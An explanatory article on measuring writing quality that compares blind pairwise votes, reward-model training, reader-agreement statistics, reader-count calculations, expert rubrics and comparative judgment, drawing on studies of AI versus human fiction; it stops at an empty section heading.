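# Evaluating writing quality with long works, sets of works, expert rubrics, rereading and reader panels

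## What a blind pairwise judgment measures and what it leaves out

Evaluating writing quality means collecting readers' judgments of texts under fixed conditions, so that other people can check the result. Companies that build language models do this to compare and train their models, and researchers do it to compare machine writing with human writing. The most common method is the blind pairwise judgment, in which a reader sees two texts together, without being told who or what wrote them, and picks the better one. The texts are usually short, often a paragraph or a page.

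A protocol is the full procedure of an evaluation, covering texts, readers, questions, timing and analysis. Protocols slower than the blind pairwise judgment have experts mark a text against written criteria, give readers whole works, or return to the same readers after days or weeks. Whether they are worth the extra time depends on how reliable and valid the quick test is. Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when readers or occasions change. Validity is the degree to which it captures the quality the evaluator wants to measure. A measurement can be reliable without being valid. For example, counting commas gives the same result every time but is almost useless for judging prose.

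### From choices to scores

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone gave pairwise comparison a mathematical basis in 1927. The method is attractive because readers do not need to share a rating scale. One reader may give a story seven out of ten and another may give it nine, but both can say which of two stories is better.

To get from a heap of choices to a ranking, analysts usually turn to the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each text (or each writer, or each AI model) a positive score $p$ and sets the probability that text $i$ beats text $j$ at

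$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

A text with a score of 3 should beat a text with a score of 1 in three comparisons out of four. The analyst finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If A beats B in 60 comparisons out of 100, A's score is 1.5 times B's. If B beats C in two comparisons out of three, B's score is twice C's. A's score is then three times C's, so the model predicts that A would beat C in three comparisons out of four, even if no reader has compared them.

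Scoring texts from pairwise judgments assumes that one number per text is enough. If half the readers always prefer A and the other half always prefer B, each text has a 50% win rate and their scores are equal. The result would be the same if every reader tossed a coin, so the scores don't show whether readers hold firm opposing opinions or no opinion at all.

Developers use the same formula in training. The journalist Max Read, in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, describes the procedure, which the field calls reinforcement learning from human feedback. A chatbot produces two or more responses to a prompt, a person picks the better one, and the developers use many such picks to build a second model that predicts a score for any response. The second model is a reward model: a model that scores texts so that developers can train another model on the scores. In the standard version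 it outputs a number $r$ for each text, and its training pushes down the quantity

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with $p = e^{r}$. The quantity is small when the chosen text scores well above the rejected one. Developers then train the chatbot to write text that earns a high score, and any error in how the reward model represents readers' taste carries over to the chatbot. Read concludes that a side-by-side vote is exactly the contest that developers train chatbots to win. When a chatbot's paragraph beats a novelist's, some of the margin may come from that training.

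### Why evaluators like it

A comparison takes a few minutes at most and needs little instruction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) paid trained writers $75 for ten quality comparisons and general readers about $15 an hour. They planned to exclude anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison.

Hiding the author matters because readers judge a text differently when they are told who wrote it. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes a set of experiments, co-authored by Justin Berg, in which readers enjoyed a story less if they believed AI had a part in it, even when the wording was identical. Presenting the AI as only a collaborator did not reliably reduce this effect. To separate the effect of the label from that of the text, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University had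 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT, under a label that was sometimes false, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The ChatGPT stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026), but readers also gave higher ratings to stories they believed a person had written. If readers had always known the true author, the ratings would have mixed these two opposing effects.

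Replacing the readers with AI judges does not remove the bias, since *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) reports that AI evaluators favor the human label even more strongly than people do. The paper suggests that literary style is especially exposed to this bias because, unlike factual accuracy, it gives a judge nothing definite to check against.

### An experiment with 10,920 judgments

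The November 2026 version of the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues is a good baseline because trained and untrained readers judged the same pairs. The team recruited 28 writers from leading American MFA programs (the Master of Fine Arts is the highest degree in creative writing for practitioners) to imitate 50 celebrated authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Each writer received twenty samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed summary of the scene to write. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 human excerpts.

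OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same prompt, and each wrote the AI text for 50 pairs. All three models date from 2024 and their makers have long since replaced them, so the win rates are little evidence of how current models would do.

The team also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 living authors, making a separate model for each author. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, partly because models still struggled with very long training examples. Each model wrote one excerpt, which the team paired with each of the three human imitations of that author, for 90 pairs in total.

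The 28 MFA writers served as the expert readers (readers with professional training in writing or criticism) and never judged their own work. The general readers, who lacked such training, were 516 college graduates from the recruitment platform Prolific. Three experts judged each pair, along with 19 general readers for a prompted pair and 21 for a fine-tuned one. Readers chose the better-written excerpt and, with the author's original on the screen, the excerpt closer to it in voice and style. They made 5,460 judgments of each kind and had to justify every choice in two or three sentences.

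The predicted share of comparisons that the AI excerpt wins was as follows:

| AI writer | Quality, experts | Quality, general readers | Style, experts | Style, general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

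Experts preferred the human writers' work to the prompted models' output, while general readers preferred the output of two of the three models. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the models' writing. The experts' preference on quality was narrow, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 0.64.

The paper's abstract gives odds ratios, which look much more dramatic, and the usual conversion misreads them. The odds ratio for experts on quality after fine-tuning is 1.87. Anyone who divides 1.87 by 2.87 gets a win rate of 0.65, which is wrong. Each judgment enters the regression as two rows, one for the AI excerpt and one for the human excerpt, so the ratio compares the odds that the AI excerpt wins with the odds that the human excerpt wins. Those odds are each other's inverse. For a win rate $w$,

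$$\text{OR} = \frac{w/(1-w)}{(1-w)/w} = \left(\frac{w}{1-w}\right)^2 \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \frac{\sqrt{\text{OR}}}{1+\sqrt{\text{OR}}}$$

The square root of 1.87 is about 1.37, and 1.37 divided by 2.37 is 0.58. The largest ratio in the abstract, 16.65 for general readers on style, comes to 0.80 by the same calculation, whereas the usual conversion would give 0.94.

The fine-tuning result calls for caution for reasons beyond the arithmetic. It rests on 30 machine excerpts, however many people read them. The error bars account for each reader making many judgments, but they do not account in the same way for the texts being a sample. The team had planned a model with separate terms for readers and prompts but dropped it when the fitting failed to converge. The breakdown by imitated author is somewhat reassuring, since the AI excerpt won most of the quality votes for 28 of the 30. Its share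 ranged from 49% for Kazuo Ishiguro and Min Jin Lee to 92% for Cheryl Strayed. The result also reflects copy-editing, because the team had GPT-4o repair grammar and awkward or inconsistent passages in the fine-tuned excerpts before readers saw them.

### How far the readers agreed

Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Kappa is agreement between raters on categories, corrected for agreement by chance:

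$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - \bar{P}_e}{1 - \bar{P}_e}$$

Here $\bar{P}$ is the observed rate of agreement and $\bar{P}_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa ranged from 0.41 to 0.67 for experts and from 0.08 to 0.26 for general readers. If verdicts split evenly, so that chance agreement is 50%, a kappa of 0.67 means two readers agree on about 84% of pairs, and a kappa of 0.08 means they agree on 54%.

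One general reader's verdict is therefore a poor guide to another's. The average can still be precise with enough readers, and how many are needed depends on how much they agree. An earlier analysis with fewer general readers found no clear gap between the two groups after fine-tuning, but the gap is clear with 516 general readers.

Experts can mostly agree on which excerpt in each pair is better even when the overall result is close. After fine-tuning, their quality votes were split fairly evenly between people and machine, yet even at their lowest kappa, 0.41, two experts would agree on about 70% of pairs. One would hope to see this if they were judging the texts in front of them.

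### Blind readers still guess

Readers can still suspect that AI wrote an excerpt when the label is removed. In the prompted condition, an excerpt's chance of winning an expert's quality vote fell from 0.69 to 0.31 as its score on Pangram, a commercial AI detector, rose from 0.1 to 0.9. Among general readers, the chance rose from 0.44 to 0.56. The team estimates that clichés explain about 16% of the link between Pangram scores and the experts' votes.

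Read has another explanation for results like these, which is that readers guess from the style which text is human and then prefer that text. His evidence includes a 2024 experiment by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, whose participants identified AI poems with 46.6% accuracy, slightly below chance. They could tell AI poems from human ones to some extent, but they took simplicity for a human trait and difficulty for machine incoherence. If this happens in quality comparisons too, the vote is partly a guess about authorship, and the winner may change as readers learn new signs of machine prose.

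The experts' written reasons count against the strong form of this view because they criticize particular sentences. Two of three readers objected to the same metaphor about uncooked spaghetti, and two picked out the same image of a tarot card. But a reader who suspects that a machine wrote the text will look for bad sentences. Evaluators could easily test this by asking readers to guess the author after they vote. Neither of the experiment's two questions was about authorship.

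### The New York Times quiz

In March 2026 Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson of The New York Times published a quiz in which readers chose between passages by people and by AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 readers took part and that 54% preferred the AI text. According to *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the quiz had five pairs of passages, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the AI passage in each pair after receiving the human passage and an instruction to craft its own version in its own voice.

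Claude received 50% of the votes against Cormac McCarthy, 49% against Ursula K. Le Guin, 44% against Hilary Mantel, 48% against Elizabeth Bishop and 65% against the astronomer Carl Sagan. These shares average about 51%, a little under the published 54%, and neither source explains the difference. Without the Sagan pair, the average drops to 48%, so a headline about whether people prefer machine writing depended on the choice of one paragraph of popular science. None of the passages in the post is longer than about 80 words.

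### What a short comparison does well

Short comparisons work for judging sentences and voice. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Paramveer Dhillon, one of the experiment's authors, says he expects the findings on style to carry over to longer writing because voice shows up quickly. With only three experts per pair, the method detected a large difference between a prompted and a fine-tuned version of the same model. Short comparisons are also a sensible first test. The LessWrong post argues that developers should concentrate on passages under 200 words, which take comparatively little effort to write and judge, because a model that cannot write a good paragraph is unlikely to write a good novel.

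### What one short comparison cannot show

Judging 450-word excerpts hardly tests structure, because they contain so little plot. To test it, an evaluator has to have readers judge long works. Dhillon says the bigger challenge is coherence across a whole book, including plot, character, pacing and consistency over tens of thousands of words, and that his team is studying this next. FlowingData (2026), a data-visualization site, guessed that passages longer than those in the Times quiz would probably favor human writers for now. A commenter on Read's essay recalls that when the critic I. A. Richards gave Cambridge students poems without the poets' names in the 1920s, he at least gave them whole poems.

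**Repetition across works.** Three of Claude's five passages in the Times quiz use the same device, a denial followed by a correction. One contains "Ambiguity was not weakness. It was survival", and another "Power is not the difficult thing. Restraint is the difficult thing". Each may please a reader who meets it once. Votes on separate pairs cannot capture the writer's reliance on one device, but a set comparison can, because it is a judgment between groups of texts, with each group from one source.

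A vote records which excerpt a reader preferred, but not why. One excerpt can lose because its prose is purple and another because its prose is flat, and a reward model that learns from votes alone receives the same signal for both. The written explanations in the experiment help, but readers chose what to mention, so the explanations can't be tallied across readers. A rubric, which is a written list of criteria with descriptions of the score levels, requires every reader to score the same features.

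Kappa measures agreement between readers, so it doesn't show whether a reader would make the same choice again. General readers could agree so little because they have firm but different tastes, or because they are nearly guessing and would choose differently a week later. Adding more readers would average out the guessing, but it would only obscure real differences in taste. Having the same readers repeat their ratings after a delay distinguishes the two explanations.

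**Lasting interest.** A reader who gives two excerpts a minute or two reports a first impression, and first impressions favor prose that is easy to take in. Dhillon says that the general readers tended to give more weight to clarity and flow than the experts did. A difficult passage may reward a second reading more than a smooth one does, but the reader votes before finding out. Rereading tests whether a text is still good the second time. A reader panel, a fixed group whom researchers observe or question repeatedly over weeks or months, shows whether people keep reading without being asked to.

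## Choosing readers and calculating how many are needed

The choice of readers can determine the result of an evaluation, as it did for prompted GPT-4o in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues. An evaluator therefore has to decide whose judgment counts before calculating how many readers to recruit.

### Two kinds of reader

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, tested whether studies of machine writing contradict each other because their readers value different things. They pooled five public datasets with a total of 1,471 stories and 101 readers, who ranged from business students to literary critics. For each story they measured 17 features, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary, changes in sentiment and how easily a language model could predict the words. They trained a classifier for each reader to predict which of two stories the reader had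 scored higher, based on the differences in the stories' features. They used the features that helped most with the prediction to estimate what the reader cared about.

The team grouped readers by these estimates and found two profiles. Surface-focused readers, who were mostly general readers, gave weight to sentence length, syntax, vocabulary and readability. Holistic readers, who were mostly experts, gave more weight to variety of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical devices and changes in sentiment. Creative writing students fell into both groups. The grouping algorithm had no information about anyone's training, so the link with expertise was not built into the method.

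It is less clear how much of the disagreement between studies the profiles explain. Readers favored the AI text in 57.6% of comparisons in the business students' dataset, 23.0% in the creative writing students', and 13.1% and 2.2% in the two datasets with expert readers. But the texts differed too. The business students read film synopses of about 80 words, the human-written ones taken from sources such as Wikipedia, and some of the students saw a true or false authorship label. The experts in the 2.2% dataset compared stories from The New Yorker with the output of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. The rating scales also differed, so the two profiles may partly reflect differences between the datasets. Chakrabarty and colleagues provide better evidence that readers differ, since both of their groups judged the same excerpts.

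Averaging two groups with opposite preferences hides their disagreement. Prompted GPT-4o received 19% of the experts' quality votes and 62% of the general readers'. If the two groups count equally, its share is about 40% and it loses. If every reader counts equally, its share is 56% and it wins, because each pair had three experts and 19 general readers. The winner then depends on how many people of each kind the team happened to recruit. It's better to report each group separately and choose the main group by the purpose of the evaluation. For example, a literary magazine has much more reason to rely on experts than a company that sells light fiction to the public.

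### Separating error from taste

Readers within a group still disagree, partly through error and partly through taste. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotators (people who label or rate texts for research), separates random variation from systematic variation. Random variation comes partly from mistakes, lapses of attention and ambiguous instructions, which *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) lists as sources of noise. Clear instructions and attention checks reduce this variation. Systematic variation includes differences in taste, which more careful reading would not settle. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that people who disagreed over chatbot replies often differed on how long a reply should be, how it should be organized, or simply what they liked.

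The pattern of disagreement sometimes shows whether it comes from error or from differences in taste. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences among AI-generated graphic designs, uses cycles in majority preferences to distinguish the two. Suppose three readers rank three stories as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority has no favorite. Readers who share one underlying order and make occasional mistakes rarely produce such cycles, but groups with different orders can produce many. Random rankings also produce some, so the analyst has to compare the observed number with the number expected by chance.

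The cycle test can't detect a split between only two factions, because the larger one wins every vote and no cycle appears. An evaluator who suspects a split between experts and general readers should instead check whether two readers from the same group agree more often than two readers from different groups.

How people read before they choose is another source of evidence. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) showed 300 people pairs of chatbot replies, with the text blurred except under the mouse pointer. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs. Their agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa) of 0.25.

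Participants reread some part of the material in 54% of trials, most often the reply they went on to choose. Rereading was more common among people who agreed with each other, while switching back and forth between the two replies was more common among those who disagreed. Those who disagreed also read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. People who switch may be undecided, which would make some of the disagreement close to random. But a difficult pair could cause both the switching and the disagreement, so the result doesn't show that telling people to reread would make them agree.

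Participants also skipped more words towards the end of a reply, especially in the one they rejected. That may do little harm with chatbot replies of about 140 words, but a story's ending can change the value of everything before it. Evaluators of fiction should therefore check that readers read to the end. They should be more careful about removing readers for disagreeing with the majority, because that also removes minority tastes and makes readers seem to agree more than they do.

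### Measuring agreement with kappa and ICC

Because kappa corrects for chance, its value depends on how often readers pick each option as well as on how often they agree. Suppose that two readers judge 100 pairs and agree on 70. If each picks the machine's text half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is

$$\frac{0.70 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.40$$

If two readers each pick the machine's text 80% of the time, their expected chance agreement is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. If they agree on 70 of 100 pairs, kappa is only 0.06. A low kappa is therefore weak evidence of careless reading when readers strongly favor one side. Evaluators should publish the raw rate of agreement alongside kappa.

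For numerical scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from the texts and not from raters or error. The version written ICC(2,1) treats the readers as a random sample from a larger population and gives the reliability of a single reader's score:

$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{text}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{text}} + \sigma^2_{\text{reader}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

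Here $\sigma^2_{\text{text}}$ is the variance between texts, $\sigma^2_{\text{reader}}$ is the variance in how generous readers are, and $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ is the remaining variance. Suppose one reader gives three stories 2, 4 and 6, and another gives them 5, 7 and 9. The second reader scores every story three points higher, so the readers rank the stories identically and the error variance is zero. The variance between texts is 4 and the variance between the readers' averages (4 and 7) is 4.5, so the ICC is $4/8.5$, or 0.47, and it is below 1 only because the second reader is more generous.

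If every reader scores every text, a generous reader raises all the scores equally and doesn't distort the comparison. An evaluator can then leave $\sigma^2_{\text{reader}}$ out of the formula, which raises the ICC in the example to 1. But if different readers score different texts, a mediocre story may win because its readers happened to be generous. The error term also includes a reader's inconsistency from one day to the next.

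### Calculating the number of readers

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability $r_k$ of an average of $k$ readers from the reliability $r_1$ of one:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}$$

Many papers publish only the reliability of the average, so it is useful to run the formula backwards. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, had five people score 200 short Persian literary texts, many of them a single sentence, on a scale from 1 to 3. Half the texts were by people and half by GPT-3.5. For creativity, the ICC of the five-person average, written ICC(2,5), was 0.489. The reliability of one reader is then

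$$r_1 = \frac{r_k}{k - (k-1)\,r_k} = \frac{0.489}{5 - 4 \times 0.489} \approx 0.16$$

To reach a target reliability $R$, the evaluator needs

$$k = \frac{R\,(1 - r_1)}{r_1\,(1 - R)}$$

readers. For a target of 0.8 this comes to 20.9, so 21. A reliability of 0.8 means, roughly, that if a second panel of 21 similar people scored the same texts, its averages would correlate with the first panel's at 0.8. The same calculation for all six qualities in the Persian study gives:

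| Quality | Reliability of five readers | Implied reliability of one | Readers needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.395 | 0.12 | 31 |
| Attractiveness | 0.399 | 0.12 | 31 |
| Emotion | 0.415 | 0.12 | 29 |
| Creativity | 0.489 | 0.16 | 21 |
| Fluency | 0.491 | 0.16 | 21 |
| Elaboration | 0.557 | 0.20 | 16 |

Five readers are too few to score individual texts on any of these qualities. The numbers should not carry over directly to stories, because single sentences give readers little to judge and a three-point scale hides small differences.

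The formula assumes that new readers resemble the old ones and make independent errors. General readers added to a panel of critics may not resemble the critics. If all the readers share a bias, their errors aren't independent, and a larger panel makes the average score more precise without removing the bias.

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, measured how reliability grows with the number of readers. They took 100 prompts from real chatbot conversations, each with two replies, and had 94 people rate the replies from 1 to 100. About half read them and the rest heard them in a synthetic voice. The paper's headline is that about nine raters are needed for good agreement, but by the usual convention, which calls 0.75 good, this holds only for audio:

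| | One rater | About nine raters | Raters needed for 0.5 | For 0.75 | For 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.241 | 0.738 | 4 | 10 | 13 |
| Audio | 0.312 | 0.806 | 3 | 7 | 9 |

The last three columns are calculated with the Spearman-Brown formula. The difference between text and audio may be due to chance ($p = 0.09$). For text, the 95% interval for a single rater's reliability is 0.170 to 0.299, so reaching a reliability of 0.8 could take from 10 to 20 readers.

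The choice of texts matters even more. On two subsets of 30 prompts, the reliability of one text rater was 0.147 and 0.085, so reaching 0.8 reliability would take 24 and 44 readers. ICC falls when texts are close in quality, because there is less real variation for readers to detect. An evaluator comparing two strong writers should therefore expect to need more readers than one comparing a mix of good and terrible texts. Only three of the 100 prompts asked for creative writing, so an evaluator of fiction should run a small pilot and calculate $r_1$ from it instead of using 0.241.

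Broukhim and colleagues also found that when GPT-4o's ratings of two written replies differed by more than 23 points, a single human rating matched the full panel's winner 78% of the time. When the AI ratings differed by less than three points, a single human rating matched 49% of the time, no better than chance. An evaluator could therefore assign fewer readers to pairs that the AI rates far apart. I would be wary of doing this for literary work, though, because AI ratings of attractiveness in the Persian study had an average correlation of only 0.07 with human ratings.

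### Why more readers cannot replace more texts

Most evaluations aim to compare two writers or two models, and the texts are only a sample of what each can produce. If a model happened to write three unusually good stories, a thousand readers would confirm that those three are good, but their ratings wouldn't show how good its other stories are. Similarly, twenty stories from one prompt mostly show how the model handles that prompt.

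For an average win rate over $N$ pairs of texts, with $K$ readings of each pair and $R$ different readers who do equal amounts of work, the squared standard error is approximately

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{pair}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{reader}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}{NK}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{pair}}$ is the variance of the win rate between pairs, and $\sigma^2_{\text{reader}}$ is the variance in readers' general leaning towards one writer. Adding readers shrinks the second and third terms but not the first.

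Suppose that a machine wins half the votes overall, that its win rate varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and that every vote comes from a different reader. The variance of a single vote is 0.25, of which 0.04 comes from the pairs and 0.21 from readers and error. The 95% margins are then:

| Pairs | Readers per pair | Total votes | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
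| 30 | 3 | 90 | ±11.9 |
| 30 | 21 | 630 | ±8.0 |
| 30 | Unlimited | Unlimited | ±7.2 |
| 210 | 3 | 630 | ±4.5 |

With 30 pairs, no number of readers can bring the margin below 7.2 points. Spreading the same 630 votes over 210 pairs brings it down to 4.5.

### Dividing a fixed budget

If texts were free, the best design for comparing two writers would use a new pair for every vote, apart from a few repeats to measure agreement. But texts cost money, especially when people write them. If a new pair costs $c_{\text{pair}}$ and one reading costs $c_{\text{reading}}$, the most precise design has

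$$K = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{pair}}}{c_{\text{reading}}} \times \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{reader}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{pair}}}}$$

readers per pair, again with a different reader for every vote. In the example above, the ratio of variances is $0.21/0.04$, or 5.25. If a pair costs as much as 20 readings, the best number of readers is about 10. A budget worth 1,000 readings then pays for 33 pairs and gives a margin of 8.4 points. Three readers per pair would give 9.9 points and fifty would give 11.0, while seven or fifteen would do almost as well as ten. If a pair costs only as much as one reading, two readers per pair are enough.

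These numbers are lower than the 21 readers for the Persian texts because the goal here is to compare two writers, and the noise in scores for single stories averages out over many stories. Ranking individual stories, or picking the best one for a prize, takes more readers because each story needs a reliable score.

The best way to divide ratings between items and raters also depends on the goal. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons between one AI model whose answers followed the human ratings and another with added noise, then looked for the smallest number of ratings that could tell them apart. For each dataset, at most 1,000 ratings were enough on at least one measure, nearly always with more than ten raters per item. Summarizing the work in *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) recommend more items for testing whether a model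 matches the majority verdict and more raters per item for capturing the range of opinion. The data were labels for toxicity, safety and job-related tweets, so the 1,000 figure may not hold for fiction. Even for data of this kind, the smallest sufficient number of ratings in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) ranged from 200 to 20,000, depending on the dataset and the measure.

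Analysts also underestimate how many ratings they need when they treat every rating as if it came from a new person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, repeated such simulations on comments that the same people had rated in batches of 20. When the simulation kept the batches together, the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. Similarly, if ten readers each judge 100 pairs, the 1,000 votes still reflect only ten people's tastes. Evaluators should therefore record which reader cast each vote, include readers and texts as separate sources of variation in the analysis, and spread the work over more people when they can.

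## Scoring by experts with a rubric

In analytic scoring, the reader gives separate marks for criteria such as coherence, prose and originality, and the evaluator combines them into a total. The separate marks show where each text is strong or weak, which a vote between two texts does not. In holistic scoring, the reader gives the whole text one mark. In comparative judgment, readers choose between pairs of texts instead of giving marks, and the evaluator builds a scale from many such choices.

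### Running the procedure

The evaluator starts by choosing criteria, preferably with people who judge writing for a living. For *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues asked eight teachers, students and writers of fiction to propose measures of creativity in short stories. The eight worked first without a story, then tested their ideas on one from The New Yorker. The researchers sorted the resulting 126 measures, many of them near duplicates, into 14 groups.

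Each score level then needs a description and, if possible, a sample text, because "good" means different things to different readers. In *Benchmark rating procedure, best of both worlds?*, Bouwer, Koster and van den Bergh (2023) used a scale with sample texts to score letters by Dutch primary school pupils. Three people had independently scored a batch of letters. From those on which the three agreed closely, the researchers picked one of average quality and others one and two standard deviations above and below it. A note explained each letter's place on the scale. The scale worked equally well for letters on another topic, but agreement fell somewhat for letters of another genre. One set of sample stories may therefore work for many fiction prompts, but probably not for essays.

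Training can be short. In one of the Dutch experiments, readers spent 15 minutes discussing the sample letters and practicing on a poor, an average and a good one. More training doesn't guarantee agreement, since trained readers still differ in what they attend to. Training can also teach readers the trainer's taste, which raises reliability without making the scores more valid.

Each reader then scores the works alone, in a different random order, without seeing the authors' names. If the evaluator also wants an overall score, readers should give it before the separate marks, because marking the parts can change their view of the whole.

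Before combining the readers' marks, the evaluator checks how closely they agree on each criterion. A criterion with low agreement needs a clearer description or more readers, and sometimes it is best to drop it. The evaluator then averages the marks for each criterion and adds the weighted averages.

### Criteria, overall scores and sample texts

Readers who are given no criteria can disagree widely. Bouwer and colleagues describe a 1961 study in which Diederich and his team asked 53 people from several professions to grade 300 texts. Every text received at least five different grades. The average correlation between readers ranged from 0.22 among business executives to 0.41 among English teachers. The readers fell into five types, depending on whether they cared most about ideas, form, style, mechanics or wording.

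To test how much a stricter procedure helps, Bouwer and colleagues had 36 untrained undergraduates mark letters in which children complained to a company about a promotion. One group gave an overall mark out of ten with five criteria in mind. Another ticked off 15 yes-or-no items, such as whether the letter had a formal salutation. A third gave an overall mark by comparing each letter with sample texts. The reliability of a single reader's marks was between 0.48 and 0.64 in every group, and the differences between the procedures may be due to chance.

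Those figures leave out differences in how generously readers mark, which is fair only if every reader marks every letter. These differences accounted for 35% of the variance in the unaided overall marks but only 8% with the checklist or the sample texts. If different readers mark different letters, the published variances imply a single-reader reliability of about 0.35 for unaided overall marks and about 0.55 for the other two procedures. A checklist or a set of sample texts is therefore most useful when an evaluation is too large for every reader to mark every text.

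When marked with the checklist, pupils who did well on one letter often did worse on the other. This inconsistency accounted for 27% of the variance, compared with 10% for unaided overall marks. Scores from a checklist written for one assignment may therefore be a poor guide to the writer's other work.

### Amabile's consensual assessment technique

The psychologist Teresa Amabile developed the consensual assessment technique, which deliberately gives experts no criteria. They rate the creativity of each work by their own sense of the field, with no training or discussion. In *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009) defend the method by pointing to literary prizes, whose juries don't add up points on a checklist.

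They had ten published writers, most of them with an MFA or a doctorate in English, rate 203 stories that students had written in ten minutes. Another 106 students rated the same stories. The ten experts' average rating had a reliability of 0.92, while the average of ten students would have had 0.53. The table lists the reliability of a single reader, calculated from these figures with the Spearman-Brown formula, next to the Dutch results.

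| Procedure | Readers | Texts | One reader | Readers needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist of 15 items | Untrained students | Children's letters | 0.54–0.64 | 3–4 |
| Overall mark | Untrained students | Children's letters | 0.48–0.60 | 3–5 |
| Overall mark with sample texts | Untrained students | Children's letters | 0.48–0.64 | 3–5 |
| Consensual assessment | Experts | Students' stories | 0.55 | 4 |
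| Consensual assessment | Students | Students' stories | 0.10 | About 35 |

Four experts would probably not be enough for published fiction. Experts agree more easily on stories that students write in ten minutes, because those stories vary a great deal in quality. A large group of students could not simply replace the experts either. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.71 for these stories, but at only 0.22 for poems in an earlier experiment.

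The ratings are also valid only within a batch, because experts compare each story with the others they have just read. A story that gets an 8 among hasty student stories may get a 4 among prizewinners. An evaluator can partly link the ratings of two batches by including the same few stories in both.

### Comparative judgment in schools

Teachers who use comparative judgment read two pupils' texts at a time and choose the better one. Each text is compared with many others, and the Bradley-Terry model turns the results into a score for every text. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Assessing extended writing* argues for the method with the example of two shades of blue. Most people can tell which is darker but struggle to rate how dark either one is from 1 to 10.

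A random selection of the 4,950 possible pairs among 100 texts is enough. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analyzed 101 datasets and concluded that ten comparisons per text are generally sufficient. They also cite an earlier guideline by Verhavert and colleagues that each text should appear in 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and in 26 to 37 for 0.90. Since each comparison covers two texts, 100 texts would take 500 to 700 comparisons for the lower target and 1,300 to 1,850 for the higher one.

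The usual measure of reliability here is the scale separation reliability:

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{SD^2 - MSE}{SD^2}$$

$SD^2$ is the variance of the texts' scores and $MSE$ is the average squared standard error of those scores. If the variance is 4 and the average squared error is 0.8, the SSR is 0.8. Kinnear and colleagues recommend a minimum of 0.8 rather than the usual 0.7. A more direct check is to divide the readers into two random groups, calculate scores from each group's judgments, and correlate the two sets of scores. This underestimates reliability because each group supplies only half the judgments. Some evaluators let software choose each new pair based on earlier results, to reduce the number of comparisons. This inflates the SSR, so random pairing is safer.

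Schools have used comparative judgment on a large scale. No More Marking's *8 years of maintaining standards in Primary Writing in England & Wales* describes a 2016 pilot with 256 pupils and more than two million pieces of writing since then. Tes, an education magazine, reports that a teacher and a senior moderator had a 70% chance of giving a piece the same grade with England's official rubric, and that comparative judgment raised this to 88%. Daisy Christodoulou, one of the researchers, attributes the increase to pooling many teachers' judgments. The comparison is therefore partly between one teacher and many, and it doesn't show that a single teacher judges better by comparing than by marking.

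### The Torrance Test of Creative Writing

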